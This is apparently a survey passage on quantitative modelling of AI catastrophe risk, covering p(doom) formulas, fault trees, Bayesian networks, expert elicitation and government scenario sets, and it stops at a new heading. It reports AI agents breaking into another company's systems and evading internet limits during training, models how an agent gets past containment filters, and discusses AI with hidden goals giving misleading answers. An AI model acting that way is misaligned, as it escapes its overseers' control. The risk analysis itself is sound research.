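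These tests may be more informative in the model than in practice. Each test in the model gives fresh evidence, but an AI system that hides its aims could pass every test for the same reason, so ten passes might give the laboratory little more evidence than one.

In *Full Speed Ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says his models don't by themselves support any policy. He also leaves out future generations, who matter most in many arguments about existential risk.

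Including them greatly lowers the acceptable launch risk. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the risk of launching against the risk that something else destroys humanity during the delay. The best time to launch is when the proportional yearly gain in the chance of a safe launch has fallen to the level of that background risk. If the background risk is 0.1% a year and research cuts the launch risk by 10% a year, humanity should wait until the launch risk is about 0.9%, compared with 18.6% in Bostrom's calculation. Binder was surprised that risks of a few percent could so easily be a rational gamble for humanity. He also worried that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept more risk, as Bostrom's figures show.

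Economists usually value the future by what people consume. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, draw a tree with four questions: whether transformative AI arrives, whether it takes over the main decisions, whether its goals are misaligned, and, if they aren't, whether it fails to correct its goals when circumstances change. The last question gives a second route to doom, which may come long after the takeover. If p₁ to p₄ are the probabilities of a "yes" to each question, then:

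P(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If every answer is 50%, the formula gives 19%. But it treats extinction next year and extinction in two centuries as the same outcome. Growiec and Prettner therefore ask what a planner acting for all of humanity would accept if AI raised economic growth from 1.75% a year to, say, 30%. They consider both certain extinction after a delay and a chance of immediate extinction. The answers below assume 30% growth, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

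| θ | Discount rate | Earliest acceptable date of certain extinction | Highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 85 years after takeover | 69% |
| 1 | 5% | 30 years after takeover | 34% |
| 1.5 | 3% | 196 years after takeover | 0.28% |

A planner who cares more about the distant future insists on a later extinction date, but also accepts a greater immediate gamble, because success would bring a long and very rich future. A single figure for P(doom) doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of risk.

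The choice of θ matters even more. Wealth can add value without limit when θ is 1, but above 1 there is a ceiling, so a planner already close to it would gain little from enormous growth and could still lose everything. Growiec and Prettner think that values above 1 fit the evidence on human behaviour, though they admit that nobody knows whether this evidence applies to human survival.

They also let the yearly danger grow with the economy. In one version, it rises with the logarithm of consumption, with coefficient ε, and humanity's expected lifespan after the takeover is √(π/(2εg)) years, where g is the growth rate. If ε is 0.001, the expected lifespan is 177 years at 5% growth but only 72 at 30%. In this version, faster growth helps cause the catastrophe, an effect that a tree with fixed probabilities would not capture.

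This planner can only accept or reject AI, whereas Bostrom's decision-maker can also wait for it to become safer. That probably makes rejection look better than it would if the planner could delay. The model also assumes that a world without an AI takeover faces no existential risk and that AI doesn't lengthen anyone's life. The gap between 0.28% and 97% therefore comes mostly from different views about what is at stake, and better forecasts of AI wouldn't remove it.

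### When people react

All these planners act as if delay had no side effects. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. It might come too early and make people unwilling to pause again when it matters. It might move the work to military projects or less careful countries. Computers and algorithms might also keep improving while nobody builds new systems, making progress more explosive when the pause ends.

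The race formula shows how large that last effect would have to be to make a pause harmful. Suppose dangerous AI exists, c is 2% and a is 8%, and a five-year pause removes the danger while it lasts but lets research continue. If c returns to 2% after the pause, the risk falls from 20% to 13%. If c rises to 4% instead, the risk is 22%. In this example, the pause reduces the risk as long as c stays below about 3.4% afterwards.

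Grossi makes a related point about the four survival stories. A failed ban could weaken later oversight, for instance if developers who evaded the ban were also better at avoiding inspectors. Suppose alignment and oversight each have a 50% chance of working if nobody attempts a ban. The risk is then 25% once AI can become extremely powerful. If a failed ban lowers oversight's chance to 30%, the risk after a failure is 0.5 × 0.7, or 35%. Attempting a ban then reduces the total risk only if the ban has at least a 29% chance of success. In a tree that keeps oversight at 50% throughout, any chance of success would justify the attempt.

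A failed attempt could also help later oversight, since it might leave behind trained inspectors and a public that takes the danger seriously. Grossi's argument doesn't show which effect would be larger.

Events in 2026 gave some evidence of how AI companies themselves react to incidents. In July OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In August Anthropic reported that it had stopped some outside security tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September another OpenAI agent got around the limits on its internet access during training, and the company announced a broader pause for its most capable models.

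These pauses should change the later probabilities in a tree. Suppose a forecaster thinks developers are equally likely to be responsive or careless. She gives serious failures a 50% probability if they are responsive and 80% if they are careless, which averages to Carlsmith's 65%. If responsive developers would pause after an incident 90% of the time and careless ones 40% of the time, seeing a pause raises her probability that developers are responsive from 50% to 69% and lowers her probability of serious failures from 65% to 59%.

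But she learned about the incident as well as the pause. If the incident shows that AI systems escape control more easily than she thought, both the 50% and the 80% should rise, and her final answer could end up above 65%. The September incident came weeks after OpenAI's first pause, which also suggests that a company can be willing to stop without being able to fix the problem. The pauses are evidence for the optimists' claim that warnings lead to action, but so far that action has been short, voluntary and limited to the company concerned.

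## Causal diagrams, Bayesian networks and quantified pathways

A probability tree shows every course of events as a separate path, so ten yes-or-no questions can produce 1,024 paths. It also makes shared causes hard to see. If competition between companies affects four later steps, the modeller must adjust the probabilities on every branch where those steps appear, and readers must compare the branches to work out why they differ. Four other types of diagram show more directly how events combine or affect one another.

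| Diagram | Question it helps to answer | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | How could this failure happen? | The failure, working back to its causes |
| Event tree | What could follow from this event? | The first event, working forward |
| Bayesian network | If we learn one thing, what should we now believe about the others? | Any variable |
| Influence diagram | Which action is best? | A choice somebody has to make |

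### Fault trees and event trees

In a fault tree, like the one in the car experiment, logic gates show how causes combine to produce the failure at the top, which engineers call the top event. The event above an AND gate happens only if all the events below it happen, while the event above an OR gate happens if at least one of them does.

Suppose a company uses two filters to keep an AI agent off the internet. The agent gets online if both filters fail, or if an employee gives it access by mistake. If the filters fail independently, with probabilities of 10% and 20%, the AND gate gives 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%. If the employee's mistake has a probability of 1%, the OR gate gives 1 − 0.98 × 0.99, or just under 3%.

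A minimal cut set is a combination of events that is enough to cause the failure, but only if all of them happen. This tree has two: the failure of both filters together, and the employee's mistake on its own. Engineers pay special attention to single-event cut sets because there is no second safeguard. If both filters run on one server, a server fault is another single-event cut set, known as a common-cause failure. A 5% chance of such a fault would raise the total from 3% to 7.8%.

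An event tree starts from an initiating event, such as the agent getting online, and branches according to whether each later safeguard works. If staff have an 80% chance of noticing in time and, once they notice, a 90% chance of stopping the agent, they fail to stop it in 28% of cases. Multiplying this by the 7.8% chance that the agent gets online gives a probability of about 2.2% that it gets online and isn't stopped. Carlsmith's tree has the same form. Engineers often combine the two diagrams, using fault trees to estimate the probability that each safeguard in the event tree fails.

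### A network with four variables

In a Bayesian network, arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. Each variable has a probability for every combination of its direct causes, and the probability of a complete set of values is the product of these:

P(X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | its direct causes) × P(X₂ | its direct causes) × … × P(Xₙ | its direct causes)

A Bayesian network uses the chain rule, except that each variable's probability is conditional only on its direct causes instead of on all earlier variables. This simplification is correct if, once a variable's direct causes are known, learning about the other earlier variables wouldn't change its probability.

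A variable with k yes-or-no causes needs 2ᵏ probabilities, one for each combination. Two causes need 4, five need 32 and ten need 1,024. Modellers therefore try to give each variable only a few direct causes.

Consider a network in which competitive pressure affects both a company's safety effort and its caution about deployment, and these two affect the chance of an accident. Pressure is equally likely to be high or low. The other probabilities are:

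| | High pressure | Low pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Strong safety effort | 30% | 80% |
| Cautious deployment | 20% | 70% |

An accident has a probability of 2% if the company makes a strong safety effort and deploys cautiously, 10% if it does only one of these, and 40% if it does neither. The network needs nine numbers, whereas a table of every combination of the four variables would need fifteen. The formula gives an accident probability of 26.3% under high pressure, 7.3% under low pressure and 16.8% overall. Leaving out pressure and treating effort and caution as independent would give 15.4%, which is too low because high pressure tends to weaken both together. Pressure has the same role here as the unknown type of world in the two-worlds example.

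If you learn that a company makes a strong safety effort, you have evidence of low pressure and should also expect more caution, so the accident probability falls to 5.5%. If a law forces the company to make that effort, the effort is not evidence about pressure, so the probability falls only to 6.4%. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who formalised Bayesian networks, also developed rules for calculating the effects of such interventions. To apply them, you remove the arrows that lead into the variable, fix its value, and leave the rest of the network unchanged.

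The difference can reverse a decision. Adding a choice and a cost turns the network into an influence diagram. If an accident costs $100 million and the law costs $11 million, someone who relies on the 5.5% expects the law to save $11.3 million and supports it. The law would save only $10.4 million, which is less than it costs.

The probability of an accident is 7.3% whether low pressure is observed or brought about, because the network has no arrow leading into pressure. The two probabilities would differ if pressure had a cause that also affected accidents directly. Suppose technical progress is equally likely to be slow or fast. Pressure is low 80% of the time when progress is slow and 20% when it is fast. Slow progress also halves each of the accident probabilities, while fast progress raises them by half. Observing low pressure now gives an accident probability of 5.1%, since progress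 is probably slow. An agreement between companies that reduced pressure without changing the pace of progress would give 7.3%. A regulator who judged the agreement by periods when pressure was low without one would overestimate how much it reduces accidents.

### Barrett and Baum's fault tree

Barrett and Baum (2016) made an early attempt to draw such a diagram for AI in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*. In the disaster they consider, people build a "seed AI" that can improve its own hardware or software. It becomes far more intelligent than humans in every respect, gains enough power to dominate the world, and uses that power to cause a catastrophe such as human extinction. In the model, they don't count humanity's loss of control as a catastrophe in itself.

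The catastrophe requires six conditions:

- An AI can become superintelligent by improving itself.
- People build a seed AI.
- Measures to contain it fail.
- People fail to give it safe goals.
- It doesn't make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

Lower layers of the tree show how some of these conditions could come about. A seed AI could have a new design, copy a whole human brain or take some other form. A whole-brain copy requires scanning a brain, translating the scan into a digital model and then running the model. Barrett and Baum add catch-all branches in several places for possibilities they have not thought of.

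They also borrow choice points from influence diagrams. Their interventions include having boards review risky research, encouraging safety research, enhancing human abilities, building limits into AI systems, and using some AIs to restrain others. A separate arrow connects each intervention to every event it might affect, because its effects may differ from one event to another. For example, a review board might stop a large, dedicated project but have little influence over an AI that emerges from existing computer networks.

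The most original feature of Barrett and Baum's model is a gate marked "AND/OR?", which represents uncertainty about the model's structure. They list four kinds of safety measure that developers could build into a seed AI, such as safe goals and goals that stay the same as the AI improves. It is unclear whether the AI would be unsafe only if all four measures failed (AND) or if any one of them did (OR).

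The choice of gate can matter far more than the probabilities. If four measures each fail independently with probability 30%, the overall probability of failure is less than 1% with an AND gate and 76% with an OR gate. Barrett and Baum suggest that a modeller could assign a probability to each gate. Someone who thinks both equally likely would get 38%. They would learn more from finding out which gate is right than from estimating the 30% more precisely.

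It is easy to confuse "and" with "or" in these models. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if limits on self-improvement fail "or" if containment of the resulting superintelligence fails. They then restate this as the AI becoming superintelligent "and" escaping containment. The second version fits their story better, since an AI that never became superintelligent would not need superintelligence containment. If each safeguard has an independent 50% chance of failing, the probability that containment fails is 75% under the first version and 25% under the second.

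The tree doesn't include numerical probabilities because many of them were very uncertain. Readers can therefore use it to identify where an intervention might help, but not to determine which intervention would help most.

### Maps of disagreement

In 2019 Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah drew an informal map of important disagreements about AI risk and how they connect, without calculating probabilities. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project set out to extend the map and eventually turn it into a numerical model. *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (Manheim, 2021) introduced a series of eight posts by project members, and a summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project*, followed in 2022.

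The model consists of linked modules. The first covers analogies, such as comparisons with human evolution, and general beliefs about intelligence. Others cover the routes to high-level machine intelligence, how suddenly its abilities might grow, whether training could produce systems that pursue goals of their own, and how much different kinds of safety research would help. These lead to modules on catastrophe, including a takeover by misaligned AI and a gradual loss of control.

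The links help to locate the source of a disagreement. For example, the chance of a very rapid rise in advanced AI's abilities depends partly on whether the AI might try to improve itself and whether it could succeed. Whether it might try depends partly on whether it will act as an agent. Two people who disagree about the chance of a rapid rise can check which of these earlier questions they answer differently.

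An arrow in MTAIR means that information about one thing should affect the estimate of another, whether or not the first causes the second. These arrows are enough for combining evidence, but as the safety-effort example shows, calculating the effect of a policy also requires knowing which arrows represent causes.

The project's numerical stage ran into difficulty before anyone could ask experts for probabilities. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, a post by Manheim in the series, explains that experts disagree about what basic terms mean and how useful they are. Two experts asked when high-level machine intelligence will arrive may give dates for different things. A question that uses a specialist term from the safety debate may get useful answers only from people who already worry about the problem, which biases the result.

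The team therefore tried a method from anthropology called pile sorting. Participants receive cards with terms from the AI safety debate, group them in whatever way seems helpful and explain their choices. The team had tested the method internally but had not yet used it with outside experts. It also had no clear way to summarise the results except by describing the discussions at length.

Manheim acknowledges that the map may be more valuable than any numbers added to it. If numbers are added, he wants the model to allow for doubts about long-term forecasts, the experts' answers and the model's own structure. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* has working numbers, but it covers Carlsmith's six premises and a few broad comparisons, and is much smaller than the MTAIR map.

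In *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, Meyer (2025), a master's student, tried to reduce the work of building such diagrams. His system uses a language model to read a text and list its claims and the connections between them. A person can check this structure before the system adds probabilities and produces a Bayesian network. Meyer says the system extracted a network from Carlsmith's report in minutes, and that doing this by hand would take weeks.

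Carlsmith's report is an easy test because it already lists its premises in order and attaches probabilities to them, while most texts are less explicit. In the thesis chapter *Discussion*, Meyer gives the example of a sentence stating that present methods might achieve alignment, but that economic incentives make technical solutions insufficient on their own. The system might record the claims about alignment and incentives without connecting them. He argues that such errors often expose real ambiguity in the original text, and that without the system most people would make no formal map at all.

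The evidence for the system's accuracy is thin, and Meyer calls the validation preliminary. For comparison, *Bucknall Case Study* describes how two people independently extracted networks by hand from another paper. The thesis's section on "red-teaming results" lists proposed tests, such as giving the system contradictory or circular arguments. Meyer writes that early results suggest formal models outperform intuition, but later in the chapter he leaves empirical validation to future work. For now, the system seems most useful for producing a first draft that a person corrects.

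### The Reactor Safety Study

Researchers who study particular harms from AI often take nuclear safety as their model. The United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 22 experts.

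*Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, an article by SaferAI, explains why nuclear regulators needed the study. The regulators had argued that physical barriers would prevent any release of radioactive material, even in the worst accident. In 1966, experts recognised that a meltdown in a large reactor could breach those barriers. Regulators then had to argue that such accidents were very unlikely, and for that they needed actual probabilities. One adviser wondered whether they dared to begin before they knew how to do the work.

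The report drew fierce criticism, and the commission partly rejected its findings in 1979. But the report had found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the dramatic failures regulators had concentrated on. The accident at Three Mile Island, four years after the study, began with such minor events. Regulators later set a benchmark that each reactor's chance of serious core damage should be less than 1 in 10,000 per year. At that limit, a hundred reactors would have an average of one such accident a century.

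SaferAI thinks imperfect numbers for AI could bring similar benefits, because critics can challenge an assumption once somebody has written it down. The comparison with reactors suggests that a rough first attempt is worthwhile, but it gives less reason to expect accurate estimates. AI risk modellers lack the failure records that reactor engineers rely on, and developers may replace a whole AI system within months.

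### Pathways with numbers

Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues adapted the nuclear approach to AI in 2025. As Jackson and colleagues describe the method, assessors work through four categories instead of starting from a list of well-known disasters. The categories are what the system can do, what it knows, what access and tools it has, and which parts of society it could affect. In each category, assessors consider the dangers of both competence and incompetence. They then trace how a feature of the system could lead to harm, and work backwards from each kind of harm to the features that could make it possible.

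The result is a report card that places risks in broad bands and records the assumptions behind them. A band is easier to defend than an exact probability when there are few past failures to count. Jackson and colleagues call the method robust, but Wisakanto co-wrote their report, so this isn't an independent assessment.

SaferAI's method produces more specific numbers. It has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios that combine a type of attacker, a type of target and a general method of attack.
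2. Break each scenario into factors that somebody can estimate.
3. Estimate each factor for attackers who don't use AI.
4. Choose measurable signs of AI ability, such as scores on tests.
5. Ask experts how an AI with a given score would change each factor.
6. Combine the factors into a distribution of possible damage.

The basic formula for a scenario is:

expected yearly damage = number of attempts × probability of success × damage per success

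Suppose attackers make 200 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs the victim $100,000. The expected annual damage is $400,000. If AI raises the number of attempts to 300 and the success rate to 3%, the expected damage becomes $900,000. It more than doubles, although the number of attempts and the success rate each rise by only half. Separating the factors also shows whether AI mainly brings in new attackers, lets existing ones make more attempts or makes each attempt more likely to succeed.

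SaferAI built models of nine cyberattack scenarios. For one of them, an attack on a small business, nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates in two rounds, and superforecasters led a discussion between the rounds. Each estimate included a best guess, lower and upper bounds, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between them. The experts expected more damage as AI improved, and were much less certain about the effects of future systems than about the effects of late-2025 systems. The step at which attackers most often fail also changed with AI's abilities, so a defence that focuses on today's most common point of failure may need to change.

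The experts' answers depended much more on one of the two tests of AI ability than on the other. SaferAI suggests that the more influential test was harder and more realistic, so it gave the experts a better idea of what an AI could do in a real attack. If so, the model can help researchers decide which tests to develop even if its damage estimates are poor.

In early 2026, Krystal Jackson, Deepika Raman and others proposed using a Bayesian network to estimate the probability that an AI-assisted cyber threat has crossed a threshold set in advance. Crossing it could trigger a response such as an audit or a pause in deployment. The network includes defences as well as attackers' abilities, so it can represent the balance between them.

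### The two proposals compared

The 2026 workshop report compares these two approaches. Its lead authors each helped write one of the two proposals, so they know the methods well but are not neutral.

| | SaferAI's scenarios | Threshold network |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | How much damage does AI add, and at which step? | Has the risk crossed a level that requires action? |
| Inputs | Past data, test scores and estimates for each factor | Estimates for each combination of causes, updated with tests and incidents |
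| Output | A distribution of yearly damage | The probability of crossing a threshold |
| Defences | Held constant as AI improves | Included as variables |
| Dependence | Factors treated as independent | Shown by arrows, which require more estimates |
| Validation | Not yet checked against real incidents | Needs continuing checks against new information on threats |

The methods differ less than their names suggest, because SaferAI also represents each scenario as a Bayesian network. They differ more in purpose. A funder choosing between defences needs to know where attacks usually fail, while a regulator enforcing a limit needs a clear procedure for deciding whether a company has exceeded it. Many workshop participants therefore expected the field to need several models.

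Participants found it harder to agree about the details. Some doubted that complex models are worth building with such poor data. Some distrusted estimates from language models acting as experts, though interest in testing them was also strong. Participants generally thought that new evidence, such as the release of a much more capable AI, should trigger an update, but they did not agree on how often models should change.

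Jackson and colleagues argue that agreement between models about which policy works best may matter more than agreement about the total risk. One model might estimate yearly damage at $1 million and another at $10 million, while both rank the same defence first. This agreement is useful evidence if the models rest on different assumptions. But it may instead result from a shared mistake, such as assuming that attackers never change their methods.

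These choices have some practical importance because the European Union's Code of Practice, which covers providers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models, calls on its signatories to both model and estimate systemic risks. Measure 3.3, on risk modelling, calls for "state of the art" methods but doesn't define them, and Jackson and colleagues say that researchers have not agreed on which methods qualify. Companies can therefore defend quite different methods as state of the art, and regulators may struggle to compare the results.

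### Getting estimates from experts

A detailed model can require more estimates than experts have time to give. SaferAI spent $10,000 and eight weeks on its one scenario with human experts. At that rate, nine scenarios would cost $90,000 and, if done one after another, take nearly a year and a half. A threshold network can be more demanding, since each added cause doubles the number of probabilities that experts must estimate for the variable it affects.

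Modellers can reduce the number of probabilities they have to estimate by assuming that each cause can produce the effect independently. They then need only one probability per cause and can calculate the rest with the formula for an OR gate, so ten causes require 10 numbers instead of 1,024. But this assumption rules out causes that are dangerous only in combination, which are common in stories about AI disasters.

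Language models could supply estimates more cheaply than human experts. In SaferAI's comparison for one scenario, the models agreed fairly well with experts about probabilities but gave more conservative figures for quantities such as the number of attackers. Jackson and colleagues warn that using models this way could be circular, because the systems providing the estimates would resemble the ones being assessed. More capable systems might also recognise the purpose of the questions and give misleading answers. Agreement with human experts doesn't establish that the models' estimates are accurate, because nobody has shown that the experts are right.

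One commenter on SaferAI's article asked why the team didn't describe an AI system to the experts and ask them to estimate the total yearly damage. He suspected that this direct estimate would be more accurate, because the experts would allow for effects that the model leaves out, such as profitable attacks attracting more attackers and heavy losses leading companies to improve their defences.

SaferAI's team replied that experts find narrow questions easier and agree about them more readily. It cited older studies in which breaking a question into parts improved people's judgements, but admitted that these may not apply to AI. It added that a single total doesn't show where the risk comes from. The commenter answered that if experts agree about every part but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how to combine the parts, and that choosing one model hides this disagreement.

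His objection seems right about accuracy, and SaferAI's reply seems right about explanation. A team could ask for estimates of both the parts and the total, as Open Philanthropy did with Carlsmith's premises, and treat a large gap between the direct estimate of the total and the one implied by the parts as a reason to look for missing effects.

### Disputed arrows and missing loops

Experts can also disagree about which arrows a diagram should contain. *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* ranks emerging technologies lowest in predictability because experts disagree about the basic causes as well as the probabilities. A modeller who asks everybody for numbers on the same diagram will get answers even from people who reject the diagram.

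A modeller can respond by building several diagrams and comparing them. Jackson and colleagues point to weather forecasting, in which analysts combine models and give more weight to those with a better record. This works well for weather because forecasters learn the next day whether they were right. For AI catastrophes, the weights would have to come from judgement or from success at predicting smaller events. Averaging the models would also hide the disagreement between them unless the modeller published each model's result.

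Because Bayesian networks can't contain loops, they can't represent feedback directly. For example, competitive pressure can contribute to an accident, which can then reduce competitive pressure, but the network can't have arrows in both directions between the two. The usual solution is to copy each variable for every period, so that this year's accident affects next year's pressure.

If an accident in the four-variable network gives the next year an 80% chance of low pressure, and pressure stays the same after a year without one, the accident probability falls from 16.8% in the first year to 15.0% in the second. The calculation is simple, but the model needs more numbers: 13 if the probabilities follow the same rules every year, and 117 over ten years if AI changes so quickly that each year needs its own estimates. Jackson and colleagues mention frequent updates and simulations of interacting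 agents as alternatives, though participants in the workshop doubted that the field had enough resources to keep up.

### False precision

A program can output an accident probability of 16.82% even if every input is a guess. In *Discussion*, Meyer replies that a modeller can use ranges and state the assumptions behind a result. He adds, as Hickman does, that vague words also express probabilities.

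Sensitivity analysis helps show which estimates most affect the result. In the four-variable network, raising the probability of an accident after weak effort and hasty deployment from 40% to 60% increases the overall accident probability from 16.8% to 23.0%. The same proportional increase in the probability after strong effort and cautious deployment, from 2% to 3%, raises the overall figure only to 17.1%. Researchers' time is therefore better spent refining the first estimate.

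But a model can be stable and still be wrong, because varying the inputs doesn't test whether the arrows are correct. Varying one input at a time may also be misleading. An AI that improves at one step of an attack will probably improve at others, so errors in the estimates may be correlated. Five factors form 10 pairs that might be related, and ten factors form 45. Jackson and colleagues warn that estimating all these relationships could add more uncertainty than it removes.

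Experiments can check some parts of a model. Researchers can set novices a test task, give a randomly chosen group access to an AI system, and compare the success rates of those with and without access. If the model predicted that AI would double the success rate and it rose by only a tenth, the modeller should correct that factor. Such a trial can't test the model's estimates of the number of attackers or the damage per attack. SaferAI says that nobody should use its present estimates directly for decisions without further validation.

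### Failures nobody has listed

Classical risk assessment works best when engineers can list most of the ways a machine might fail. A general-purpose AI system can take on many tasks in unfamiliar settings, and its users may not recognise a wrong answer. Wisakanto's categories make the search for failures more systematic, and Barrett and Baum's catch-all branches cover those the search misses. Someone still has to estimate the probability of those branches, and the mechanics in Fischhoff's car experiment set theirs far too low.

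Workshop participants suggested that many current methods give a lower bound on the total risk, since they cover only some scenarios. A lower bound can show that a risk is too high but can't show that it is acceptable. Suppose a regulator allows at most a 1% yearly chance of damage above $1 billion, and the scenarios a company chose to assess have a combined chance of 0.4%. The company has not shown that it meets the limit, because the scenarios it left out might add more than 0.6%.

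The total is a lower bound only if the estimates for the included scenarios are not too high. SaferAI assumes that defences stay the same while attackers' AI improves, which probably overstates the damage. It also leaves out some scenarios, which lowers the total. Nobody knows which error is larger, so the total could be too high or too low.

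## Scenarios and conditional forecasts

Governments have to plan for advanced AI before anyone can say how likely its outcomes are, so many use scenarios instead of risk estimates. A forecast gives a probability or a range for something people can later check, such as a 20% chance that AI does half of all office work by the end of 2030. A scenario is a coherent description of one way the future could unfold, with or without a probability. A scenario set contains several scenarios, chosen to differ in ways that matter for a decision.

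A set of scenarios can be useful without probabilities. For example, a minister who checks her employment policy against a scenario in which AI replaces most office workers may notice that the policy relies on income tax from those workers. Probabilities can change which policy she should choose only if different policies do best in different scenarios.

### How people make a set

The simplest method is to take two uncertain factors, give each two values and cross them. The World Economic Forum's *Here are four ways AI and talent trends could reshape jobs* (2026) crosses the pace of AI progress with workforce readiness to produce four futures for 2030. Four scenarios are easy to remember, but every other factor has to be treated as a detail within them.

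Adding factors quickly produces too many combinations. Morphological analysis lists several values for each of many factors, then removes the combinations that contradict themselves. Suppose a planner chooses four factors:

- AI progress stalls, continues or accelerates.
- A few companies control the best systems, or anyone can use them.
- Few people lose their jobs, or many do.
- Countries compete, or they agree on strict controls.

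These give 3 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 24 combinations. The planner then looks for pairs of values that can't occur together.

| Pair removed | Combinations removed | Combinations left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24 |
| Stalled progress with many job losses | 4 | 20 |
| Accelerating progress with few job losses | 4 | 16 |
| Open access with strict controls | 4 (another 2 had already gone) | 12 |

Checking pairs takes much less work in larger problems. Ten factors with three values each have 59,049 combinations but only 405 pairs of values. However, the method can miss a contradiction that appears only when three values combine, and removing a pair amounts to giving it a probability of zero. A planner who thinks AI might accelerate while laws or customers keep people in their jobs has to restore three of the removed combinations.

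Kilian, Ventura and Bailey applied morphological analysis to advanced AI in *Examining the Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence and the Question of Control* (2023). They also surveyed experts about the likelihood and impact of different possibilities, which most government scenario teams don't do. The experts were more confident that many AI systems would interact than that a single powerful agent would emerge, and they were especially worried about failed alignment and influence-seeking AI systems.

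### The British and OECD scenarios

The British government's scientific advisers made their first set of AI scenarios in 2023 with more than 70 experts. Five factors, each with two extreme values, gave 32 combinations. Removing the contradictory ones left 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. The latest edition, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), has six factors: the abilities of AI, access to it, security, international cooperation, adoption and job losses. The 2023 set treated the last two as one factor. Each factor now has a scale from 1 to 5, which allows 15,625 combinations, and the office again describes five scenarios.

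In the "Slow Burn" scenario, progress slows and AI disrupts less than people expected. Progress is also slow in "Open Frontier", but freely available AI systems help criminals as well as businesses. Progress continues in "Augmented Growth", where most workers adapt, and in "Transformation Economy", where many lose their jobs and the profits go abroad. In "Take-Off", AI systems outperform experts at almost every mental task, have hidden goals and control critical systems.

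The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) bases its scenarios mainly on the pace of progress. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes futures in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It scores AI in each scenario on nine abilities, including language, creativity, memory and physical manipulation. Each scenario also has two variants with different patterns of abilities. For example, one variant of continued progress has "Forgetful AI", and the other has AI that works only in digital settings.

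| | British set, June 2026 | OECD set, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Six factors, five scenarios | Four rates of progress, eight variants |
| Slowest future for 2030 | AI writes nearly all code but struggles with open-ended work | AI stays at roughly its 2025 level |
| Fastest future for 2030 | AI outperforms experts at virtually all mental tasks | AI matches or surpasses humans at mental tasks, though robots mostly lag |
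| Probabilities | Outside the project's scope | Deliberately not given |

The slowest futures differ partly because AI improved between the two projects. The OECD paper by Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025, while the British office gave its lowest ability score to systems much more capable than those of mid-2026. Progress could still stall, but it would now do so at a higher level than in the OECD paper.

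Hobbs and colleagues found too little evidence to rule out any of their four scenarios, and the experts they consulted agreed. This does not mean that the four are equally likely. Readers who treat the middle scenario in a set as the forecast, or who give every scenario the same probability, add probabilities that the scenarios' writers declined to give.

The British scenarios, like Aaronson and Barak's five worlds, would make poor end states for a tree, because the office expects the real future to mix them or move between them. The scenarios also assume that the British government takes no new action, which lets officials test a policy against them but makes them unrealistic as predictions.

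Five scenarios can't show every important combination. "Take-Off" combines very capable AI with poor security, and no scenario pairs such AI with good security. An official who tests a strict licensing law against this set will see what harm the law might prevent in a dangerous take-off, but not what benefits it might block in a safe one. The office also acknowledges that it generally assumes more capable AI will be more widely used, although law, cost or distrust could prevent that.

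The office also writes that more data can't resolve uncertainty of this kind. That claim seems too strong, since the office rewrote every scenario in response to three years of data. Its more modest point, that nobody can yet give reliable probabilities for such broad futures, is easier to defend.

### Choosing a policy that works in many futures

The stated aim in the earlier edition of the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* is to find a course of action that can withstand a range of conditions. Robust decision making is a procedure for doing this. Robert Lempert and colleagues at the American research institute RAND developed it in the early 2000s for problems such as climate policy.

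Analysts start with some candidate policies and use a computer model to test them in hundreds or thousands of possible futures. They look for the conditions under which the leading policy fails, change the policy to cope with those conditions and test it again. In this method, the analysis produces the scenarios, which describe the futures in which a policy fails.

A small example shows how the result can differ from that of maximising expected value. Suppose a government can promote AI with few rules, license it strictly, or promote it while preparing emergency powers. The numbers are each policy's value in each future.

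| | Progress slows | Progress continues | Take-off | Expected value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed probability | 50% | 40% | 10% | | |
| Few rules | 100 | 80 | −100 | 72 | 140 |
| Strict licensing | 40 | 50 | 40 | 44 | 60 |
| Promotion with emergency powers | 80 | 70 | 10 | 69 | 30 |

Regret is the difference between a policy's value and that of the best policy for the same future. Having few rules gives the highest expected value, but in a take-off it is 140 points worse than strict licensing. Promotion with emergency powers is never more than 30 points worse than the best choice. If any value of at least zero is acceptable, it is also acceptable in every future, unlike having few rules.

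The comparison also shows that the choice depends on the probability of a take-off. If the other two futures keep their relative odds, having few rules is better than preparing emergency powers only while that probability is below about 12%. The government doesn't need to agree on an exact figure, only on whether it is above or below this threshold. This is another break-even calculation, so it suits people who distrust exact risk estimates.

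Robust decision making still requires judgement about likelihood. If the chance of a take-off were one in a million, it would make little sense to give up 20 points in the most likely future to guard against it. Somebody must also decide which futures to include in the table, and adding one extreme future can change which policy looks robust. The method is most useful when people disagree about the probabilities but agree fairly well about how each policy would perform, whereas with AI they often disagree about both.

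### AI 2027: a story with one late branch

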